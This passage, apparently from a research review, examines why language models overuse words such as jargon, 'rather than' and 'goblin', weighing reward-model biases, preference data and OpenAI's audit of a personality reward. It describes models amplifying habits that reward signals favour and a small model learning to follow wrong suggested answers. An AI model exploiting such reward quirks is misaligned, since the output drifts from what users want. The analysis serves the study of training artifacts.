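For comparison, the reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, and people chose it in 33.7%. For vagueness, skew was about 61% and miscalibration was also above 50%. The models chose answers with more structure, such as lists, 89.5% of the time, but people liked these about as much, so miscalibration was only about 15%.

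The paper treats jargon as a feature that reward models favor too much. The models chose answers rewritten in jargon far more often than people did, but still slightly less than half of the time. The paper's main figure, that models prefer the altered answers in over 60% of cases, covers all five features.

If a reward model scores an answer the same with or without a word, it does not reward the chat model for using that word more or less often. Overuse learned in supervised fine-tuning could therefore survive preference training.

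The miscalibration figure is harder to interpret than it looks. If reward models chose jargon in 47.5% of pairs and people in 20.9%, with no relation between their choices, they would disagree in

0.475 × (1 − 0.209) + (1 − 0.475) × 0.209 ≈ 48.5%

of pairs. The reported figure of over 50% therefore suggests that the reward models' scores barely reflect which jargon versions people liked. But the human majorities may be nearly random too, since the agreement rate is about what we would expect if participants did not distinguish between pairs. A reward model that always chose the plain version would disagree with the majority in only 20.9% of pairs.

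Three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) compared the same answers and also tended to choose the altered versions more often than people did. However, they differed most from people on length and vagueness, not jargon.

Newer reward models may respond differently to jargon. Fein and colleagues found that biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist in five high-quality reward models, but those results are not about jargon.

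### Jargon in the training data

All four reward models were trained on the Skywork collection, which combines several preference datasets. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o label whether each answer in 2,500 of its pairs contained jargon. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, it was the preferred answer 54.4% of the time.

In the Bradley-Terry formula, 54.4% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.18 in favor of jargon. The figure is also uncertain. If 500 of the pairs had jargon in only one answer, for example, the standard error would be about 2.2 percentage points, and 54.4% would be just two standard errors above an even split.

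Even a small imbalance could have a large effect on skew. If a reward model added 0.18 to the score of every jargon version and nothing else differed, its skew would be 100%. The four models scored the jargon version higher in fewer than half of the pairs, so if they learned such a bonus, other changes in the answers often outweighed it.

The bonus could fully explain the difference between reward models and people only if the models' reward gaps were otherwise small. Suppose that without the bonus, a reward model would choose jargon as often as people do, and that its reward gaps follow a normal distribution. Adding 0.18 would raise its skew from 20.9% to 47.5% only if the gaps had a standard deviation of about 0.24, meaning the model scored the two answers in most pairs almost equally. With a standard deviation of 1, the same bonus would raise the skew to only about 26%. The imbalance may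 have contributed, but is probably too small to explain the whole difference unless training amplified it.

It is also unclear why jargon won slightly more often in the training data but lost heavily in the experiment. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the jargon more when the two answers were otherwise similar. Jargon in ordinary answers may also tend to accompany expertise. Someone who asks about a programming error may need the technical terms, and an answer that uses them may also be more accurate. The labels record whether each question was technical, so counting the non-technical questions separately would help test this.

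### Training reward models to disfavor jargon

To reduce the reward models' biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained them further on new pairs. They started with Skywork pairs in which neither answer contained jargon and had GPT-4o add jargon to the rejected answer. The chosen answer stayed the same and still counted as better. They made 750 such pairs and added 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

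They did the same for the other features, with different numbers of examples. Average miscalibration across all five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average difference between the models' skew and people's fell by 10.6 percentage points, to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

The improvement for jargon was much larger than average. Skew fell by 25.8 points to about 21.7%, almost the same as the human figure. Miscalibration fell by 17.0 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 31.1). It fell even more for vagueness but rose slightly for structure and sycophancy.

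Nearly all of the drop in miscalibration for jargon could have come from the models choosing it less often. If their choices were unrelated to people's both before and after the new training, this change alone would reduce miscalibration by 15 points, from 48.5% to 33.5%. There is little sign that the models learned to recognize when people like jargon.

The test was also easy, because GPT-4o used the same instruction to add jargon to the training and test answers. The reward models may have learned to penalize GPT-4o's version of jargon, and might respond differently to a human expert's. The experiment did not include training a chat model against the corrected reward models, so it cannot show whether the correction would change how a chatbot writes.

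It also does not show that the 54.4% imbalance caused the original bias, since new examples can change a preference whatever its source. A better test would be to remove the imbalance from the Skywork data, retrain the reward models from the same starting point, and check whether their skew falls.

### What else a rewrite changes

A language model that rewrites an answer rarely changes only the intended feature. It may also correct spelling, improve the formatting or add information. If those changes raise the reward model's score, an experimenter could mistake their effect for an effect of jargon.

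Bharadwaj and colleagues used a correction developed in *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), which is to rewrite the answer twice. Suppose that jargon lowers an answer's score by 0.3, but GPT-4o also tidies the answer as it adds the jargon, which raises the score by 0.5. The jargon version scores 0.2 higher than the original, so jargon seems to raise the score. If GPT-4o then turns the jargon version back into plain language, both rewrites are equally tidy. The jargon version scores 0.3 lower than the plain rewrite, which is the true effect of jargon.

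Reber and colleagues tested the double rewrite on a feature that should not matter, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that did, then had GPT-4o rewrite them to begin with a consonant. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 because GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling. Based on that rewrite alone, the vowel would appear to lower the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to restore the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly showed no effect. Across the whole dataset, the double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the single rewrite's error grew as they added more.

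The correction is valid only if the unwanted changes are the same on average in both directions and their effect on the score does not depend on the feature under test. The first condition is doubtful for jargon, because GPT-4o may add specific facts when it makes an answer more technical and remove them when it makes one simpler. A second rewrite would not cancel that difference.

In one example from *RATE*, GPT-4o rewrote a positive film review as negative, then rewrote that version as positive. The negative version kept the original's phrase "jumble of subplots", but the final version had "a rich tapestry of subplots". A test of positive sentiment on this review would also measure the reward model's reaction to the ornate word "tapestry".

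### Ornate words in the rewrites for complexity

Reber and colleagues also had GPT-4o make answers more complex, and it often used ornate words to do so. An article that "discusses" a decision became one that "delves into" it, and a coffeehouse's "significant" role became "pivotal". The one-word answer "Drama" became a sentence about drama's "multifaceted expressions".

They print ten randomly chosen examples with scores from ArmoRM, an open reward model. The complex version outscored the plain rewrite in seven of them but outscored the original in only five. Across all ten, the complex version scored an average of 0.006 higher than the plain rewrite, with a standard error of about 0.004. If each were equally likely to score higher, the complex version would win seven or more times out of ten about 17% of the time, so these examples are at most a hint that the reward model favors this style.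 Some of the complex versions also added content, including "Drama", though it scored lower than its plain rewrite.

The larger comparisons in *RATE* call for similar caution. When Reber and colleagues directly compared the scores of complex and simple answers in existing data, complexity appeared to have a much larger effect than in their double-rewrite estimate.

### Adding and removing a feature

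In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to suggest why a reward model preferred one answer to another. To test each suggestion, a second language model added the suggested feature to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. The suggestion passed if adding the feature raised the first answer's score and removing it lowered the other's.

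Requiring both results guards against edits that simply damage the text, because damage would lower the score in both directions. The trained systems' suggestions passed both tests 38% to 48% of the time, depending on the system and the reward model. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, about 25% would pass. The test measures only whether the score rose or fell, so a very small effect counts as much as a large one.

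One feature He and colleagues identified for a 7-billion-parameter reward model is "polished prestige style", formal or technical wording that makes similar content seem more expert. Their example changes "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%." The reworded sentence is much closer to ornate vocabulary than "hemodynamic homeostasis" is.

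The finding is weak evidence for a general preference. It comes from only 50 pairs of answers, and the instructions for suggesting features already listed "prestige language" as a possible shortcut. A separate analysis of the same reward model found that it favors answers that respond plainly and avoid embellishment. The model may reward formal wording in some answers and plain wording in others.

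Experimenters can also limit rewrite error by making smaller changes. *DynaCF* (2026) describes a method that uses simple substitutions and fixed rules instead of free rewriting by a language model, and discards results that differ too much from the original. Using this method on pairs such as "intricate" and "complex" would come close to a word-swap test.

### How close jargon is to ornate vocabulary

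Jargon and ornate words can slow readers down and also make an author seem knowledgeable. The participants in this experiment mostly did not favor jargon, but they had time to read and had to explain their choices.

But jargon, unlike a word such as "intricate", can make an answer impossible to understand. A reader who does not know "adipocyte lipolysis" cannot tell what the answer claims about exercise. So the participants probably dislike ornate words less than they dislike jargon, if they dislike them at all.

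Rewriting an answer in jargon can also change its meaning. "Lipolysis", the breakdown of fat, is more specific than "healthy body weight", so a reward model may score it higher for its precision. If reward models tolerate jargon because it seems informative, they may not tolerate "intricate" in the same way, particularly since they tend to score common words higher.

Unlike technical terms, which belong to a subject, ornate words such as "delve" and "underscore" fit almost any topic. A rewrite that kept every technical term and changed only the general words, for instance "shows" to "underscores", would test more directly whether raters and reward models prefer ornate words.

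## "Rather than": a phrase that raters reward and readers find annoying

In papers on language technology, "rather than" is about seven times as common as it was in 2019. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, looked for the cause in preference data, reward models and the training stages of one open model. Human raters tended to choose answers that contained the phrase, and reward models gave sentences higher scores when they contained it. But preference training did not make the phrase more common in the one model they could follow from stage to stage.

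Although "rather than" is not ornate, the study is relevant to ornate words because a preference for "intricate" would also have to act through judges' choices, reward scores and training. Unlike most ornate words, "rather than" is also common enough to count in preference data.

### The rise of the phrase

Zamaraeva and colleagues compared 4,744 papers from 2019 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on natural language processing (NLP), with 1,821 NLP papers posted online in 2026. Use of "rather than" rose from 0.134 to 0.993 times per 1,000 words, and the share of papers containing it rose from 36% to 94%.

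Some authors may have switched to "rather than" from a synonym. "Instead of" fell from 0.165 to 0.105 uses per 1,000 words, and "as opposed to" from 0.025 to 0.007. But these declines total less than a tenth of the rise in "rather than". Most of the new uses are therefore contrasts that earlier authors would have worded differently or left out. "Intricate", by contrast, usually replaces a plainer word.

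The researchers also had models write papers from the titles and abstracts of 200 of the 2019 papers. GPT-4o used "rather than" about as rarely as the human authors (0.08 times per 1,000 words, against 0.11), while two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6-sol, used it 1.62 and 1.98 times per 1,000 words. Three Claude models, tested on a smaller set of titles, used it 0.72 to 0.89 times. Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o used "intricate" at 119 times the human rate, so it overused that word but not "rather than". A general taste for impressive writing among raters would not easily explain this difference.

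### Which uses annoyed readers

Two of the researchers judged 1,000 sentences containing "rather than", without knowing which papers or years they came from. They saw each sentence with its neighbors and marked whether the use annoyed them. The junior annotator found 11.5% of the 2026 uses annoying and 1.6% of the 2019 uses. The senior annotator found 8.3% of the 2026 uses annoying and none from 2019. Both had expected the 2026 uses to annoy them more, and a sentence's style may have hinted at its year.

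The two annotators seldom agreed on which uses were annoying. The junior annotator marked 91 and the senior 66, but they both marked only 19 of the same uses, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Their agreement on this label, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When a sentence was repeated, each annotator agreed with their own earlier judgment more than with the other annotator, so most of the disagreement seems to come from differences in taste.

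The uses that annoyed readers tended to praise the authors' own choice and disparage the alternative. A language model rated how favorably each sentence presented the two, on a scale from −2 to 2. The gap between the two ratings averaged 2.21 points in the uses that annoyed the junior annotator and 0.86 in the others. For the senior annotator, the averages were 1.62 and 0.94. Disavowals, in which authors decline to make a stronger claim about their own work, were also irritating, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". Readers were therefore reacting at least partly to how the phrase was used.

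Even a low rate of annoyance adds up over a paper. If each use has an 11.5% chance of annoying a reader, independently of the others, a paper with six uses, the 2026 median, has a chance of

1 − (1 − 0.115)⁶ ≈ 52%

of containing at least one annoying use. Applying this method to all the 2026 papers, Zamaraeva and colleagues estimate that 51% contain a use that would annoy the junior annotator and 42% one that would annoy the senior.

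### What raters and LLM judges chose

The researchers then examined four open preference datasets. People judged the answers in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, while LLMs judged those in UltraFeedback and in the data for Tülu 3, an open chat model built on Llama 3.1. For each pair of answers, the researchers recorded which ones contained the phrase, and they estimated how much the phrase changed an answer's odds of being chosen, controlling for length. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. The table also gives each ratio as the share of pairs in which the answer with the phrase would win if the two answers were otherwise equally attractive.

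| Dataset | Judge | Pairs | Odds ratio, "rather than" | Win rate | Odds ratio, "instead of" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | people | 7,000 | 1.37 | 57.8% | 1.23 |
| HelpSteer3 | people | 22,000 | 1.24 | 55.4% | 1.31 |
| Tülu 3 | GPT-4o | 270,000 | 1.09 | 52.2% | 0.90 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 61,000 | 0.99 | 49.7% | 0.92 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the human preferences correspond to reward gaps of 0.31 and 0.22, two to three times the gap of 0.10 in Juzek and Ward's second experiment. The LLM judges showed a small preference in one dataset and none in the other. These results are a poor test of whether LLM judges reward their own habits, since GPT-4o hardly overuses the phrase.

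The analysis has no control for quality, so the phrase may seem to help only because better models use it more often. The instructions to raters could also make it seem to help. Raters for HelpSteer2 were told to prefer answers that push back on a false premise or express uncertainty when a question has no definite answer (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2-Preference*). If a user asks why Edison invented the telephone, a good answer has to say that Bell did, and "Bell rather than Edison" is a natural way to say it. A rater who chose that answer would be following the guidelines, whatever she thought of the phrase.

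HelpSteer2 also leaves out the closest decisions. Three to five people judged most pairs, and Wang and colleagues dropped the 22% of the sample where the average preference was near zero. A single phrase should matter most when two answers are nearly equal, so its effect should be harder to detect in the remaining pairs.

The other contrast phrases also give reason for doubt. HelpSteer3's raters favored "instead of" even more than "rather than", yet "instead of" became less common in papers. HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback show the largest effects for "not only ... but" (odds ratios of 1.41 and 1.39), which rose only from 0.079 to 0.119 uses per 1,000 words. If preferences like these had driven the change, the most favored phrases should have risen most. But these datasets contain general requests to chatbots, and the companies behind the newest models may have used quite different data.

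A study of Chinese shows how much controlling for length can matter. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", another construction that chat models overuse. It appeared in 14.7% more chosen than rejected answers in the Tülu 3 data, and in 26.5% more in the data for OLMo 2. After controls for length and the share of Chinese text, the odds ratios were 0.95 and 1.04, neither reliably different from 1.

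### Sentences with and without the phrase

To test the phrase more directly, Zamaraeva and colleagues had four reward models from the Skywork family score 424 sentences from the papers. Each reward model saw a request to continue a paper from the preceding sentence, followed by one of three versions of the next sentence:

1. the original
2. the original with the "rather than" clause deleted
3. the original with that clause replaced by one of the same length that contains no contrast

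The table shows the average differences in score.

| Reward model | Original minus deleted | Replaced minus deleted | Original minus replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.54 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.46 | 1.33 | 1.13 |

Deleting the "rather than" clause lowered the score in every model, but replacing it with another clause of the same length recovered 54% to 70% of the loss. Without that replacement as a comparison, the phrase's effect on the score would have seemed two to three times as large as it was. The original still scored higher than the replacement in 67% to 71% of sentences, depending on the model.

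This remaining difference may not be a reward for the phrase. The original clause came from the paper itself, while Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the replacement to fill a gap, so the replacement may fit less well. The researchers did not test the reverse swap, inserting "rather than" into sentences that lacked it. The 90 sentences from 2019 offer a partial check, because if poor fit explained the whole difference, the difference should be about as large there. It was smaller for all four reward models, and clear for only two. Poor fit therefore probably isn't the whole explanation, though 90 sentences is a small sample.

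The replacement also changed the sentence's meaning. Changing only "rather than" to "instead of" would be closer to swapping "intricate" for "complex". If the score did not change, the reward models would be responding to the contrast itself or to the information in it.

For three of the four reward models, the "rather than" clause raised the score more in sentences that annoyed the junior annotator than in those that did not, even with the clause's length held fixed. This result is tentative because it rests on 40 annoying sentences, and the senior annotator's labels showed no reliable difference.

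Peng and colleagues did control for quality. They reordered each Mandarin "not X, but Y" as "Y, not X" and kept only pairs in which another language model gave both versions the same quality scores. Three reward models scored the original order higher in 73% to 78% of the untied pairs. A fourth did so in 55%, and a fifth in only 36%. Each figure comes from only about 40 to 50 pairs, but such preferences seem to depend heavily on the reward model.

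They also tested whether LLM judges liked the construction only where it was needed. For each use, Claude Sonnet 5.5 compared the original answer with a version that stated only Y, and the researchers converted its verdicts to a scale on which 0.5 is a tie. The original averaged 0.632 where the context gave a reason to reject X and 0.630 where it didn't. GPT-6.1-sol's preference was much weaker (0.519 where the contrast was unneeded) but depended just as little on context. These judges rewarded the construction whether or not it served a purpose, which is how overuse could begin.

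### Instructions to be honest

Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that the phrase spreads because companies train models to be honest and to avoid overclaiming. A model can easily sound careful by mentioning a stronger claim and declining to make it.

UltraFeedback allows a test of part of this idea. It gave each model a randomly chosen instruction, such as to be helpful or honest, before the model answered. Because the choice was random, a difference in wording between the groups is an effect of the instruction. Compared with the helpfulness instruction, the honesty instruction raised the odds of "rather than" by 15% and of "not X but Y" by 34%, and lowered the odds of "not only ... but" by 32%.

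The effect on "rather than" is real but small. If 5% of answers contained the phrase under the helpfulness instruction, about 5.7% would under the honesty instruction. An instruction to state a confidence level did not increase its use (odds ratio 0.85), which counts against the claim that models use the phrase to seem well calibrated. The evidence is also limited because the models date from 2023 and instructing a model to be honest differs from training it to be honest.

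The argument has another gap. In UltraFeedback, asking for honesty produced slightly more uses of "rather than", but the GPT-4 judge, which scored answers for honesty among other things, did not favor answers with the phrase.

### Before and after preference training

The most direct test of the training step uses Tülu 3, whose developers released a version of the model from each training stage. Zamaraeva and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter versions the titles and abstracts of real papers and had them write papers from these. The table gives uses of "rather than" per 1,000 words.

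| Stage of Tülu 3 | Titles from 2019 | Titles from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| After DPO | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Final model | 0.04 | 0.21 |

There is no sign that preference training increased use of the phrase. However, the models wrote short papers, so the rates for the three versions are based on only 23, 21 and 26 uses. A doubling after DPO would probably have been visible, but an increase of a quarter could easily have gone unnoticed.

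The result is still informative because DPO used the same preference data in which "rather than" had an odds ratio of 1.09. Training on this measurable preference produced no visible habit of using the phrase, but the preference was small, so its effect may have been too small to see.

In Tülu 3, judges favored the previous contrast, but training did not make it more common. Peng and colleagues found that the Mandarin construction did become more common between supervised fine-tuning and DPO, in both Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, but the preference data show no reliable advantage for it once length is controlled. It appeared in only 161 of the Tülu 3 answers, so a real preference could have gone undetected.

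The newsletter Cybernetic Forests attributes "it's not X, it's Y" to a different stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this stage, a model writes out its reasoning on problems whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces the language it used when it got the answer right. A model that often corrects itself while solving problems might learn to correct things in general. Tülu 3 used "rather than" no more often after this kind of training than before, though again the model is small and the counts are low.

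Zamaraeva and colleagues conclude that post-training does not necessarily produce the habit, and that the cause probably lies in the data and goals of commercial developers. This may be right, but the claim is hard to test because outsiders cannot inspect that data. Zamaraeva and colleagues say a better test would need a model that has the habit and whose training is fully documented.

### What a single comparison cannot show

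The researchers' main conjecture is that the phrase is a side effect of judging answers in pairs. Within one answer, declining to make a stronger claim may seem careful. The habit becomes annoying only when it recurs throughout a paper, or across a hundred answers read over several weeks, and no one compares those as a group.

The limitation is built into the reward model, because the Bradley-Terry formula scores an answer using only that answer and its prompt. The phrase therefore adds as much to the score the hundredth time a user reads it as the first. Once a language model uses the phrase habitually, both answers in a pair will often contain it, and then the rater's choice doesn't show whether she likes it.

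Raters can notice repetition within a long answer, and someone who judges answers all day may tire of a phrase and start preferring answers without it, as participants may have done with "delve". But raters can tire of a phrase only after models have started using it habitually.

The conjecture also holds only if the harm from repetition grows faster than the number of uses. Suppose that nine uses in ten are each worth 0.2 points to a reader and the tenth takes away 1 point. The average use is then worth 0.08 points, and eight uses are worth 0.64. Pairwise judgments would measure this average correctly, and readers would be right to want more of the phrase. Repetition can make a helpful phrase harmful only if later uses annoy readers more than earlier ones, or if one bad use spoils the whole text.

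There is little evidence so far that repetition makes the phrase more annoying. The junior annotator marked 9% of uses as annoying when another "rather than" appeared nearby and 12% when none did. The senior annotator's rates were 7% and 9%. The junior annotator felt increasingly irritated during the work, but marked about as many uses annoying at the end as at the beginning. The senior annotator marked more uses from papers that rely heavily on the phrase, but had not read those papers, so repetition within them cannot be the reason. However, the annotators read isolated sentences in random order, which is not much like reading a paper, and the study was not designed to measure how annoyance builds up.

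Raters and annotators may also disagree because they judged different kinds of text. The raters judged chatbot answers to general questions, while the annotators were researchers judging scientific prose. A disavowal could be welcome in advice about a medical symptom but irritating in a paper's introduction, even the first time a reader sees one.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would randomly split one pool of readers into two groups. The first group would read twenty answers that use "rather than", and the second would read twenty that don't. Both groups would then compare other answers with and without the phrase. If the conjecture is right, the first group will prefer the answers without the phrase, and the second will prefer the answers with it. If both groups prefer the phrase equally often, repetition is not the explanation.

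The training step needs a separate test. Peng and colleagues propose retraining a model several times from the same starting point, with the same prompts and amount of training, and editing only the preference pairs that contain the construction. One could add a version in which judges compare batches of twenty answers. If training on pairwise judgments makes the phrase more frequent and training on batch judgments does not, that would be strong evidence for the conjecture.

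### Does the argument carry over to "intricate"?

Judging answers one at a time can hide the overuse of any word. In the study by Reinhart and colleagues, GPT-4o used "tapestry" in 23% of its outputs. A rater who saw the word in one answer would have had no reason to object, because the ordinary procedure gives neither the rater nor the reward model any information about how often a word appears in other answers.

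But this explains only why nothing stops a habit from growing, not why the word is preferred in the first place. The evidence for such a preference is weaker for ornate words than for "rather than". A "rather than" clause adds length and information, and reward models give higher scores for both. Replacing "complex" with "intricate" adds neither, so the results for "rather than" don't show whether raters or reward models prefer ornate words.

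The annotators also showed no sign of finding text with more ornate words more annoying. Zamaraeva and colleagues counted the style words that Kobak and colleagues had found more often than expected in recent abstracts. For the junior annotator, the text around annoying uses of "rather than" contained 5.1 of these words per 100, compared with 4.8 around the other uses. For the senior annotator, it contained 4.4, compared with 4.8. Neither difference is significant.

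An analyst could easily apply the same method to "intricate" by counting it in the chosen and rejected answers of the same four datasets, with the same control for length. If 1% of answers contained the word, about 440 pairs in HelpSteer3 would have it in only one answer. That is enough to reliably detect a preference of about 57%, but not one of 52.4%. The Tülu 3 data would contain about 5,300 such pairs, enough to detect a preference of 52%, but GPT-4o made those judgments.

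## The "goblin" habit that OpenAI traced to a reward signal

Zamaraeva and colleagues suspected that "rather than" spread because of commercial companies' data and goals, which outsiders cannot inspect. OpenAI has inspected its own training, and its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that one of the rewards used to train ChatGPT unintentionally favored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. "Goblin" is not ornate, but this is the clearest public case of a company tracing an overused word to a reward signal.

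### The rise of "goblin"

The models used the creatures in metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins."

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines these as recurring expressions that have little to do with what a passage needs to communicate. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gives no absolute rates, so the 175% rise could be from 4 to 11 mentions per 100,000 answers or from 4 to 11 per 100.

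With GPT-5.4 the increase was larger, and OpenAI found that the mentions came mostly from users who had selected "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT offered. These users' conversations began with a hidden instruction, or system prompt, which told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions. Per answer, that is

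(0.667 / 0.025) / (0.333 / 0.975) ≈ 78

times as many mentions as in the other answers.

PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions of goblins rose by 3,881% in the Nerdy personality, 737% in Quirky, 265% in Friendly and 64% in the default. They fell in Efficient and Professional.

A model told to be playful will use more playful metaphors, so the system prompt explains part of the concentration. But the prompt does not mention goblins, and it would not by itself explain why they became more common with each release. OpenAI therefore suspected the training that taught the model to adopt personalities.

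### The audit

OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to go through answers that its models had written during reinforcement learning:

1. It separated the answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" from answers to the same task that did not.
2. It compared the rewards that the two groups had received.
3. It repeated the comparison across the datasets used in training.

The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

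Comparing answers to the same task keeps differences between tasks from skewing the result. A request for a fantasy story may produce both more mentions of goblins and higher scores than a request for tax advice, and pooling the two would make it look as if mentioning goblins raised the score.

But the percentage, like skew in the jargon experiment, ignores the size of the difference. OpenAI also doesn't say how many datasets it examined. The smallest number that could give 76.2% is 21, with a positive difference in 16. If positive and negative differences were equally likely, at least 16 of 21 would be positive about 1.3% of the time. That is fairly strong evidence if OpenAI checked only one reward, but weaker if it checked many and reported the one that stood out. With ten unrelated rewards, at least one would reach 16 of 21 by chance about one time in eight. OpenAI already suspected personality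 training, which makes a coincidence less likely.

### The word or the playfulness

OpenAI writes that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures", but its audit did not test the same answers with the creature words replaced, so the published comparison cannot show whether the creatures themselves earned the extra reward. Answers that called something a goblin were probably more playful in other ways too, and OpenAI had designed the reward to encourage playfulness. The same answers might have scored just as well with "pest" in place of "goblin".

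A word can become more common in either case. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show this with an equation from evolutionary biology:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

For a single word, s is 1 if an answer contains it and 0 if not, and T is the share of answers that contain it. The ratio ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive whenever answers with the word gain more probability, on average, than answers without it, whatever the reason.

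Soubki and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation of 512 prompts, each with 16 possible answers. The reward depended only on a hidden quality, but the answers also had a trait that did not affect the reward. Training made the trait more common when it tended to accompany high quality and rarer when it tended to accompany poor quality. They call this effect "trait hitchhiking".

OpenAI's comparison is therefore better at finding words that training will amplify than at finding what raises the reward. The remedy depends on what raises the reward. If it was the word "goblin" itself, removing the bonus for that word would be enough, but if it was a kind of joke, the model could make the same joke with another creature. OpenAI found other creatures in later training data, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which suggests the habit was broader than one or two words.

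This kind of training can only amplify what a model already writes at least occasionally. A commenter on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a LessWrong post about the habit, points out that older technical writing often blamed mysterious faults on "gremlins". The model may have picked up the metaphor from such writing before any reward favored it.

### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet the creatures also appeared in other answers. To see why, the company tracked how often the model mentioned them during training, and found that the rates with and without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion. In an invented example, if mentions rose from 1% to 4% of answers with the prompt, they would rise from 0.01% to about 0.04% without it.

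This is plausible because the same network produces both kinds of answer. An adjustment that makes "goblin" more probable after one prompt can make it more probable after others, unless training also teaches the model to use the word only after the first. But the rates would also rise together if some other part of training favored the words everywhere. To rule that out, OpenAI would have needed a second training run without the Nerdy reward.

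In the released models, the increase was much less even across personalities. According to PC Gamer's figures, mentions were about 40 times as frequent in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2 with the Nerdy personality, but only 1.64 times as frequent with the default. Other training may have limited the habit in ordinary answers, and people who choose a personality may also ask different questions. Still, the habit seems to have spread only modestly to the default personality by that point.

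In a controlled experiment, Soubki and colleagues observed a habit persist where it no longer helped. They trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model learned to follow them, and in later tests it followed almost every wrong one. It did not learn the habit when the suggestions were right only 10% or 25% of the time, or when there were no suggestions. They could attribute the habit to how often the suggestions were right because they changed nothing else, but OpenAI's account includes no such comparison.

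### The loop through fine-tuning data

OpenAI describes a second way for the habit to spread. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If a reward has made goblins more common in those answers, fine-tuning teaches the model to mention goblins more often, and some of these new mentions may end up in later training data. The habit can then continue without the original reward.

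OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found "many" examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It doesn't say how many, or which of them came from models trained with the Nerdy reward. It checked whether the words fitted their context and concluded that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

The loop makes it harder to find the stage of training at which a word becomes common. If a model learned "goblin" from an earlier model's answers, it would already have the habit before preference training. Comparing the model before and after that training would then point to fine-tuning, even though the original cause was a reward applied to a different model. Similarly, if preference training does not make "intricate" more common in a model such as Tülu 3, it could still have done so in an older model whose answers supplied the fine-tuning examples.

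### The fixes and GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after launching GPT-5.4. It also removed the reward that favored the creatures and filtered training data that contained creature words.

After OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4's answers dropped, but this doesn't show whether the reward caused the habit. Nerdy answers had contained two-thirds of the mentions, so withdrawing the personality would have removed most of them even if training had played no role.

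GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI never offered a Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. The increase shows that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. It could have come from the fine-tuning examples, the reward, or both, and OpenAI does not separate their effects.

OpenAI employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction there as a stopgap. It began "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" and made an exception for when they were clearly relevant. According to Mother Jones, Wired reported the instruction on April 28, and OpenAI published its explanation the next day. The explanation includes a command that lets users run Codex without the instruction.

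Models that began training after these changes would be the closest thing to a test of the explanation. But OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data at about the same time, so if those models mentioned goblins less often, it would be unclear which change caused the decline.

### Missing evidence

OpenAI does not report the average score difference between answers with and without the words. That figure is needed to compare this reward with the small preferences that Juzek and Ward measured, and to calculate how much the reward should have increased the words' use.

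OpenAI does not say who or what produced the scores, although Mother Jones writes that human evaluators ranked playful answers highly. The reward could have come from a reward model trained on human choices, or from an LLM judge with written instructions to look for a nerdy style. Human ratings would be evidence that raters like a distinctive word, at least when asked to reward playfulness, but an LLM judge's scores would not be evidence of people's taste.

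In *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, Bogdanovici also notes that there are no confidence intervals and no estimate of how much the prompt, the reward and the fine-tuning data each contributed.

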